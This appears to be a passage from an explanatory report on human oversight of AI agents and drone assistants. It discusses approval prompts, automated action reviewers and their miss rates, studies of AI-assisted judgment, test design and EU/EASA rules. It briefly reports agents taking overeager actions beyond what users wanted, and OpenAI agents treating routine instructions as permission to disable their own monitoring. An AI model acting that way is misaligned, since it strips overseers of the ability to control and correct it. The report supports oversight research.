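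Suppose the engineers who ordered the bridge inspection keep years of photographs in a badly organised archive. A developer asks a coding agent to make the archive searchable by pier without losing any pictures. Most of the agent's actions, such as reading files or running tests, are harmless. But a command that removes duplicates might also delete originals, and an upload might put the pictures on a public website.

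### Why people approve out of habit

An approval prompt shows the person a proposed action and waits for an answer, which is management by consent for one action at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before every command and file change. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands freely. In its default mode, it asks only when an action would go beyond the sandbox.

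Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one action in 100 is harmful, someone who judges every action correctly will still approve the other 99.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

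The published counts also show how far the misses overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the reviewer and the testers. The actual number was 110, only slightly more than chance would produce. But the testers missed so many commands that they would have added little as a second check. Letting them refuse commands the reviewer had allowed would have stopped six more and raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

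The testers probably did worse than developers would on their own projects, because they had nothing at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is low. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like growing habit or fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

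Like the operators of reliable automation in earlier experiments, these users seldom find anything wrong when they check. The prompts also interrupt other work, and Mirsky and colleagues list repeated approval requests among the practical limits of human oversight. People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the difference doesn't show that they are good at spotting harm.

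Too many permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency at OpenAI, where some users had also written standing permissions that were much too broad. Requiring approval for every action can therefore protect less than requiring it for only a few.

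### How a reviewer sorts actions

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with a reviewer. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and reverse them later.
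3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the archive project, the agent could read the list of photographs under the first tier and rewrite the search page under the second. The command to remove duplicates would go to the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In the second, it reasons more carefully about the actions flagged in the first and allows those it now considers safe. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

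The second figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the reviewer is an improvement for people who would otherwise have no checks, but warns that it is arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A developer who writes "tidy up the archive" has not clearly agreed to the deletion of any photographs, and one who approved a single deletion has not approved all later ones. Agents can make the same mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

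The companies disagree about how much information the reviewer should receive. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the delegate's actions, but not the delegate's explanations or the results of its actions. Leaving these out keeps the delegate's account of events from influencing the verdict, and including them made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Without them, however, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the delegate tries to delete a folder the developer never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the delegate found the name in a file or made it up. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* also receives the delegate's visible messages and relevant results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything.

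A delegate can also hand part of its work to a second agent, which then gets its instructions from the delegate. A reviewer that looked only at the second agent would treat those instructions as the user's. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for, and check again when the results come back.

### Blocking an action or asking the person

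In both companies' products, the reviewer mostly allows or blocks an action rather than asking the person. When it blocks an action, it gives the delegate a reason, and the delegate looks for a safer way to continue. The person becomes involved if the delegate decides to ask or if blocks accumulate. Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its current work after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

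Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. The reviewer handled the other 720, each of which would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the denied cases, the delegate found a safer alternative, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would allow. To measure how well it prevents harm, the OpenAI team used artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of them. Artificial cases are easier to collect than real ones but may also be easier to recognise, so this figure does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

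Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as did 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and a model did the grading. Users had also chosen their own mode, so people doing riskier work might have chosen manual approval more often.

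Both companies let the user overrule some blocks. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Whoever sets the policy therefore has the final say over some actions, much as the railway company's rule limits the bridge operator. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending private data outside, but the user can still leave auto mode or carry them out by hand.

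### A day with 200 actions

Suppose the archive agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them harmful. A tired developer who reads all 200 misses 40% of the harmful ones, so an average of 0.8 harmful actions (2 × 0.40) take effect each day.

With an automated reviewer, the developer reads only ten actions. The reviewer misses 15% of the 2 harmful actions, or 0.3 on average, and forwards the other 1.7 along with 8.3 harmless ones. The developer, now less tired, misses 10% of the 1.7, or 0.17. In total, 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.47 harmful actions get through.

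The arrangement also saves time. Reading 200 actions at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, while reading ten actions at one minute each takes 10 minutes.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|
| Tired developer reads all 200 | 0.80 |
| Reviewer forwards ten to a fresh developer | 0.47 |
| The same, but the reviewer misses 30% | 0.74 |
| The same, but the developer still misses 40% | 0.98 |
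| Reviewer blocks the ten itself | 0.30 |
| Careful developer reads all 200 and misses 10% | 0.20 |

The most important assumption is that the developer becomes more attentive when there is less to read. If the developer still misses 40% of the harmful actions they read, more harmful actions take effect with the reviewer than without it. Either of them can let a harmful action through, because the developer never reads what the reviewer allows and can approve what it forwards. By contrast, when two inspectors check the same picture, an error gets through only if both miss it.

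In general, if the reviewer misses a share *r* of harmful actions and the developer misses a share *h* of those forwarded, the share that takes effect is *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*. This is never smaller than *h*, so the arrangement can help only by lowering *h*. If the reviewer misses 15%, the developer must miss less than about 29% of the forwarded harmful actions for the arrangement to beat the tired developer. If the developer misses 10%, the reviewer must miss less than about 33%.

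The developer may do somewhat better with the reviewer in place, because about one in six of the forwarded actions is harmful, compared with one in 100 before, so checking is more often worthwhile. But even the testers who had answered few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If the developer missed 83% of the forwarded harmful actions, about 1.7 of the two harmful actions would still take effect (0.3 let through by the reviewer + 1.7 × 0.83 missed by the developer), and the reviewer would do little more than save time.

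This is a good argument for having the reviewer block actions itself, as both companies do. The drawback is that the delegate must work around 8.3 harmless actions a day that the reviewer wrongly blocks. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, there would be fewer than one a day. A compromise would be to block actions that nobody could undo and forward to the developer only those where the developer's intent is unclear to the reviewer, since the developer can best clarify it.

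### Helping people judge what an AI produces

If the developer has to decide, the reviewer can try to make the decision easier. Researchers have tested this on a related task, in which a second AI helps people judge the quality of AI output. In 2024, OpenAI published a study of CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in such output. According to the summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people with its help did no better than CriticGPT alone.

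Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to get better results from combining a human with an AI assistant. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. They built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

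The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the voters were right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

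Next, the researchers gave separate groups different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Some groups saw only search results, or search results and selected quotations. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Quotations without a verdict worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% versus 61.5%).

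People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant.

Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when voters had quotations to help them with the difficult sentences. Some of this rise may be due to practice, because the comparison used unaided ratings from an earlier round and many people had since done more of these tasks. By a later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, quotations made no significant difference, and showing people everything, including the verdict and the confidence, made them less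 accurate than giving them no help.

For the archive agent, this suggests that a request to the developer should start with facts. "This command deletes 412 files, and 37 have no copy elsewhere" is more useful than "Probably safe, 80% confident," because the developer can check the facts and may notice something the reviewer overlooked. But the raters in the first round averaged about 25 sentences an hour, or well over two minutes each, and a developer who spends five seconds on a prompt may read neither version properly.

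### Reviewers that resemble the delegate

The reviewer's miss rate depends partly on which agent it is reviewing. Anthropic's reviewer ran on a Claude model and judged Claude's actions, and OpenAI's ran on a GPT model and judged Codex's actions. The test on images of legal evidence suggested that similar models may make the same error more often than a model and a person would.

Automated reviewers may also be too lenient. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. The models preferred their own output to better human work.

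*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* also considers why this happens. Models may prefer familiar text, which includes their own. Some research links self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, but the evidence is only correlational. A model may instead favour a certain style, and so both write in it and reward it.

The explanations lead to different remedies. If recognition is the cause, removing signs of who wrote the text might help. If the cause is a shared taste, the reviewer would also favour another model with the same style, and only a different kind of reviewer would help. Neither explanation applies neatly to actions, because a command to delete files has little style and the reviewer decides whether to allow it instead of comparing it with a person's version. The risk seems greater when a model reviews finished code.

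A separate reviewer still has an advantage over an agent that checks itself. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

The 200-action example needs no separate term for the reviewer's resemblance to the delegate if the 15% was measured on this delegate's own actions. If it was measured on another model's actions, the real figure could be higher, and at 30% the reviewer would lose almost all of its benefit over the tired developer. A reviewer from another company might miss different things, but it might also miss more, so a developer would need to compare both reviewers on the same actions before switching.

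### How developers supervise coding agents

Supervising an agent involves more than approving its actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing only overall patterns may come too late. They expect supervision to shift to before the agent starts and after it finishes.

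Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed how developers actually divide their effort. Their 19 participants had between three and 26 years of experience and regularly used coding agents. In a 90-minute video call, each spent about 40 minutes on a task from a real project while thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's five functions and asked each participant to draw a diagram of their own way of supervising. Combining the diagrams with the recordings produced seven stages, which relate to Sheridan's functions as follows:

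| Sheridan's function | Work the developers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote down the goal, limits and signs of success, often revising them with an AI's criticism |
| Teach | Mostly corrected the agent afterwards, since the written plan already served as its first instructions |
| Monitor | Read the agent's reasoning and changes, or left it alone and did something else; reviewed the finished work by reading code, running tests and trying it out |
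| Intervene | Gave the agent new instructions, stopped it and planned again, or fixed the problem by hand |
| Learn | Sometimes recorded lessons in files that the agent would read in later tasks |

The developers' work differed from Sheridan's account in two main ways. Waiting became a separate stage, during which some developers supervised other agents and one watched videos. Reviewing finished work also became separate from monitoring it in progress. One developer explained that a plan never captures everything they want, so they see the gaps only in the result.

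The researchers also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, with 12,912 comments from mid-May to mid-August 2026. In a first sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. This fits the shift that Baum and colleagues expected, but the counts reflect what people chose to write about, and developers may spend a long time watching an agent without finding anything to post.

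Many of the developers in these discussions had built their own automated reviewers. Some used models from several companies because they thought each had different blind spots. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, since a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Several still read the code themselves after the automated reviews. One reason to automate review, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), is that agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

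Developers also worried about losing track of how their software worked. One regularly rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent "to keep the map in my head". Drone pilots lost situation awareness in the same way when they accepted a single ready-made plan, but a developer's loss can build up over months.

Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of these habits led to better software. Explaining Sheridan's functions first may have influenced how participants divided up their work, although the researchers told them they could ignore the scheme. A 40-minute task is also too short to show how supervision changes when an agent runs overnight. The study is strong evidence that experienced developers do these kinds of work, but it provides only weak evidence about which kinds are worth the time.

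### Taking over by hand

Participants fixed problems by hand when the change was small or when instructing the agent further seemed likely to take longer. This is fairly simple with code because the developer can edit a file after the agent has stopped, and both can compare the old and new versions.

Supervising a computer-using agent is harder because the person and the agent may share the same mouse, keyboard and windows. OpenAI leaves more control to the person in this case. Its automated reviewer can approve a visit to a new website in a browser, but Codex's requests to operate an application on the user's computer still go to the user.

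Suppose the archive agent is filling in an order for more storage, and the developer takes over to enter the payment details. The developer also switches to a cheaper plan, which moves the buttons on the page. If the agent then continues from its last screenshot, it may click where "Back" used to be and confirm the order.

The agent should therefore have no control of the mouse and keyboard while the developer has control, and it should look at the screen again before its next action. The developer should be able to take control with one movement but should have to take a deliberate step to give it back, so that the agent does not resume when the developer pauses, for example to find a credit card.

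The reviewer also needs a record of what the developer has changed by hand. If it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, it might block the agent's next step because nobody seems to have chosen the cheaper plan, or allow a step that relies on the old one. A short note from the developer, such as "I changed the plan; don't place the order yet", would give the agent and the reviewer the same instruction.

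In the workflow that Park and colleagues describe, a developer's manual fix goes back to review. This second review is especially useful after the developer takes over from the agent, because an automated reviewer that checks only the agent's actions will not catch the developer's mistakes.

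## Testing the pair and approving it for use

Testing an assistant by itself does not show how well it works with an operator, who may check less because of it or dismiss its warnings. Testers therefore have to compare the pair with the arrangements it could replace by giving each the same job.

### Which arrangements to compare

For the bridge, testers could run one simulated inspection, with the same faults at the same moments, under four conditions:

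- Operator alone. The difference between this and the pair is what the assistant adds. Neither the ALLY experiment nor the trials of the helicopter associate scored people working without an assistant.
- Assistant alone, with permission to act on its own proposals in the simulator. This shows what the operator adds, which may be nothing, as in the CriticGPT study.
- Two operators. A second person costs more than a program but can also answer the phone.
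- Operator with the assistant.

Testing an operator with a plain alarm as a comparison is often worthwhile. A low-battery buzzer needs no AI, and if it prevents as many errors as the assistant does, the assistant isn't worth its cost and complexity.

Testers can have the same operators work both with and without the assistant, then compare each operator's results. Half should start with the assistant and half without it, so that improvement from practice doesn't favor either condition.

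### What to measure

| Measure | How to measure it at the bridge | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed delegate errors | The share of planted faults that nobody corrects | Counting a fault as caught when the assistant reported it but the operator dismissed the report |
| Response time | Seconds from the start of a fault to the order that deals with it | Leaving out operators who never responded |
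| Wrong interventions | Unnecessary or harmful steps by the assistant, and how many the operator reversed | Relying on operators' ratings, since they may not have noticed the mistake |
| Workload | Ratings after each session, and performance on a small side task | Sessions so easy that every arrangement scores well |
| Situation awareness | Freezing the simulation and asking where each drone is and what it will do next | Asking operators to rate their own awareness |
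| Recovery | Making the assistant fall silent or give wrong advice after a long reliable spell | Repeating the failure, since operators check more carefully after the first one |

Recovery takes the most operators to test because each operator can experience a first failure only once. Testers should also run the same fault with operators who have no assistant. If those operators notice the fault sooner, relying on the assistant probably slowed the others down.

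### NASA's drone assistant

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues compared operators with and without an assistant in a 2024 NASA simulation. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones that were mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. In both conditions, the pilots had a library of "plays", or ready-made sets of actions. One play sent drones back to base, another landed them immediately at a chosen site, and a third gave one drone's remaining route to another drone.

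The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. The pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the library, but only the pilot could start it. The researchers scripted the changes in risk beforehand, so the study tested how pilots respond to such an assistant but did not test whether software can estimate risk reliably.

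Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, with a simple and a complex emergency in each condition. In the simple emergency, one drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the complex one, a change in the weather affected all four drones. The order of the conditions varied between pilots.

The pilots' average ratings after the trials were very similar:

| Rating | With the assistant | Without it |
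|---|---|---|
| Workload | 20.93 | 22.37 |
| Situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.25 | 27.40 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |

None of these differences was significant, and the paper's abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance either. But the pilots' actions differed a great deal:

| Emergency | Pilots who acted, with the assistant | Pilots who acted, without it | Average time to first action, with and without (seconds) |
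|---|---|---|---|
| Failing battery | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 43.0 and 77.5 |
| Bad weather | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 and 66.8 |

Most pilots without the assistant never noticed the failing battery. The average times understate the difference because they exclude pilots who did not act. The 43.0-second average is also uncertain because the published table lists only five pilots for it, although all ten acted.

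The pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant. Nine of the ten strongly agreed that it was useful for the mission, and one wrote, "Reminder from HAT [the assistant] made sure I didn't miss anything." All ten found the displayed information sufficient with the assistant, but only seven did without it. Several wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask.

One questionnaire item did differ significantly (p = 0.045). With the assistant, pilots agreed more strongly that the control station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 out of 5, versus 4.0 without it). But this was one of four similar statements. If the assistant made no difference and the four tests were independent, at least one would reach the 0.05 level about 19% of the time.

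The awareness ratings illustrate why testers should not rely on self-assessment. Without the assistant, eight of the ten pilots took no action on a failing battery, yet the average awareness rating was almost the same as with the assistant. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the simple and the complex emergency, so Dulchinos and colleagues concluded that the complex one was not hard enough. They were also unsure whether pilots had rated their trust in the assistant or in the whole control station.

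The study has two larger gaps. Pilots without the assistant had to monitor the batteries and weather themselves, so a plain alarm might have produced much of the improvement. The study also did not test wrong advice. In each emergency, only half the pilots previewed a play before starting it with the assistant's help, and nine of the ten followed its recommendations both times. The tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. Following good advice quickly helped here, but the study does not show how many pilots would have caught a bad recommendation.

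### What ten pilots can reveal

A study's power is its chance of finding a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. When each pilot works in both conditions, power depends on *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the pilots' individual differences. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 level, the number of pilots needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² + 2 = 7.84 / *d*² + 2.

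The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 2 is a correction for small samples. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation requires 7.84 + 2, or ten pilots after rounding up. Detecting half a standard deviation requires 31.4 + 2, or 34 pilots, and detecting a fifth of one requires about 200. With ten pilots, the test would detect a real difference of half a standard deviation less than a third of the time.

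Suppose the pilots' individual differences in awareness score had a standard deviation of 7 points, which is plausible given how widely the scores varied. The study could then reliably detect only an average difference of about 7 points on a scale with a maximum of 46. A 3-point effect in either direction would probably have gone undetected. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the assistant had no effect on awareness, and the same applies to workload and trust.

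But ten pilots are enough to detect a very large effect. In the battery emergency, eight pilots acted only with the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, each of the eight would have been equally likely to act only with it or only without it, and the chance of all eight doing the same would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. For the weather emergency, the same calculation with five pilots gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%.

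The paper gives the counts without such a test, and a test chosen after seeing the results is less convincing than one planned beforehand. The battery result is still hard to dismiss as chance. The study provides fairly good evidence that the assistant's alerts led pilots to act on a problem they would otherwise have missed, but little evidence about the assistant's other effects. Dulchinos and colleagues called the study exploratory and recommended a more rigorous one with more participants and trials.

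The nearest follow-up is a later simulation from the same NASA centre, presented in Braun (2025), *Lessons Learned*. Each of the 11 participants supervised six drones delivering supplies after a hurricane. They had trouble spacing the launches so that a traffic management system would accept them. A typical participant completed 83% of the task, and one outlier completed only 55%. Braun suggests that automation could propose launch times, but the slides do not compare results with and without an assistant.

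Field trials would be more realistic but are still seldom possible. In Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, the researcher Adams says the US has no real multi-drone systems that people could use in this way for disaster response.

### Planning for rare failures

To measure a rare failure, such as the pair missing a drone on the railway, testers need many trials that contain a fault, because trials without one don't show whether the pair would notice it.

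Suppose the pair handles 300 faults without missing any. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A limit of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials without a failure, or 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

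One miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 475 trials in total, with no further misses. The NASA pilots acted in all 20 trials with the assistant, but the true rate of inaction could still be as high as 14%, even if those trials were independent.

The trials were not independent, because each pilot flew two of them. If one operator in 20 habitually ignores the assistant, 300 trials with ten operators may easily include no such person. Testing should therefore cover many operators and include the bad light, radio delays and interruptions of real inspections.

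Testing the assistant and the operator separately might seem quicker than testing them together. The assistant can process thousands of recorded faults without an operator. Suppose it misses 2% of them, and operators then catch all 60 of the missed faults that testers give them. The operators' miss rate on such faults is below about 3/60, or 5%, so the pair's miss rate should be below 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. Showing this takes 60 human trials, instead of the 3,000 needed when testing the pair together.

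Testing operators on one assistant failure after another saves time only by making failures unrealistically common, and the operators will soon stop trusting the assistant. In normal work, they would see it miss only one fault in 50, so 60 misses would require 3,000 faults. A compromise would be to have 60 operators each work for two hours with a reliable assistant and then encounter one miss. This would take 120 hours in total and test the operators after they have had time to become less careful.

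The shortcut also assumes that somebody corrects every fault the assistant reports. It does not cover wrong interventions, so testers have to count separately how often the assistant sends a drone somewhere dangerous when nothing had been wrong.

### EASA's classes of assistance

The evidence an assistant needs for approval depends partly on how much authority it has. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classified assistants by authority in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Its classes build on the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. The examples below apply the classes to the bridge.

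| Class | What the AI does | The user's authority | Example at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Predicts which drone will run low first |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggests a route |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Sends a drone home if the operator does not veto it |
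| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and adjusts the division of tasks as work proceeds | Partial | Takes over drone 4 when the operator seems overloaded |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Works largely by itself | Limited to overriding it for safety, after an alert | Runs the inspection and alerts a remote operator to emergencies |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Works without a user | None | Runs the inspection with nobody watching |

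EASA's terms are easy to misread because the cooperative relation between an operator and an assistant is closer to what EASA calls "collaboration" than to what it calls "cooperation". In EASA's collaboration, the user and the AI pursue a shared goal and can change who does what. Its cooperation means that the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal, with the division of tasks fixed in advance.

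A system takes the highest class of any of its functions, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher class. If the bridge assistant suggests routes all day but may take over a drone once a year, it is in class 2B. Removing that one permission could lower the class and reduce the evidence required.

In classes 2A and 2B, the user must be able to intervene in the AI's decisions and actions. A takeover by the AI that the operator cannot cancel would not meet this condition. The classes cover only systems that use machine learning, so they would not apply to a fixed rule in ordinary software that keeps drones off the line when a train is due.

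The concept paper also asks applicants to describe how people will use the system, including when the AI is not performing as expected, which recovery tests examine. It covers only models that do not learn after EASA approves them. If the supplier of the bridge assistant replaced its model every few months, somebody would have to decide which of the 3,000 trials to repeat.

EASA is still developing its approval rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to add them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to classes 3A and 3B.

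In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that the effort of approving a tool should depend on how much people rely on it. A tool may need no separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. Since operators tend to check a trusted assistant less, an applicant who relies on such checks should have to show that they take place.

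### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The supplier has to enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state, so a stop button that left a drone hovering over the railway would not be enough.

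These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive areas such as hiring and policing.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their connection with products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

A system already in use before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Article 14 affects aviation indirectly, because EU lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

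An assistant may fall outside these requirements. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for user assistance or convenience. The bridge assistant would have a safety function if its supplier sold it to keep drones away from trains, but perhaps not if the supplier sold it only to suggest efficient routes. Operators might come to rely on it for safety in either case, and its mistakes would be just as dangerous.

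Article 14 also requires suppliers to help people stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little, since reminders to verify an aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's crew experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the law for focusing on suppliers without adequately addressing the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce.

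Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so a machine assistant cannot serve as the second checker. Police and border authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Who answers for the assistant's command?

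Article 14 requires suppliers to make human oversight possible, but it does not determine who is responsible for a particular command. Suppose drone 2 runs low on battery, the assistant announces that it will send the drone home, and nobody objects within 60 seconds. On the way, the drone hits a walker on the riverbank. The activity log lists the assistant as the sender, but an assistant cannot compensate the walker or be dismissed, so investigators have to find out which people influenced the command.

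The operator has the most to explain if they read the message, saw the walker on the camera picture and let the time run out. If two batteries ran low together and the operator was still dealing with the other drone, whoever chose the 60-second window has to explain why it allowed for only one message. The supplier has to answer for a route that ignored a marked footpath. The highways authority may have to explain why it made one person responsible for both four drones and a telephone.

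More than one of these people may be responsible. To show what each of them did, the log should record the rule that permitted the command, who approved that rule, which version of the assistant was running, and when the message appeared on the operator's screen. An entry that read only "no veto" would make the operator look responsible even if another window had hidden the message.

### Does naming a responsible person give that person control?

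An organisation can write the operator's name beside every command in the authority table without changing what the operator can do. The operator may then be blamed for decisions that the assistant's speed, the screen design or the number of drones had effectively determined already. EASA partly accepts this objection. In its conference paper, it warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

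One reply is that a person can be responsible without controlling each action. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an AI agent's goals and limits must answer for the results, even when not at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. By answering they mean giving reasons for the rules one set, which they distinguish from being blamed. After an accident, the question is whether those rules suited the person's role and whether the person reviewed and revised them as carefully as the risks required.

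This works well for a developer who writes an agent's instructions and can change them after seeing the results. It is less convincing for a bridge operator whose employer supplies a finished authority table, since the operator could not take precautions when somebody else chose the 60-second window. Baum and colleagues allow for this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to appoint a competent overseer, and the supplier to deliver a system that people can oversee. They also argue that setting rules and keeping logs just for show does not count as oversight, and that an organisation should not deploy a system that nobody can genuinely oversee.

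With so many people answerable, each may blame the others. Baum and colleagues consider this easier to manage than having nobody responsible. It would help to agree before the first flight who answers for each rule.

Another reply is to give operators real control and check that they have it. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that control is meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the system behaves predictably enough. The highways authority could test both before making operators answerable for the low-battery veto. In a simulator, with the usual phone calls and other drones to watch, the assistant would announce many sensible flights home and a few dangerous ones. If operators vetoed the dangerous flights in time, the authority could reasonably expect them to do the same at the bridge. If most let the time run out, the authority would have to allow more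 time, reduce the number of drones or take responsibility for those flights itself.
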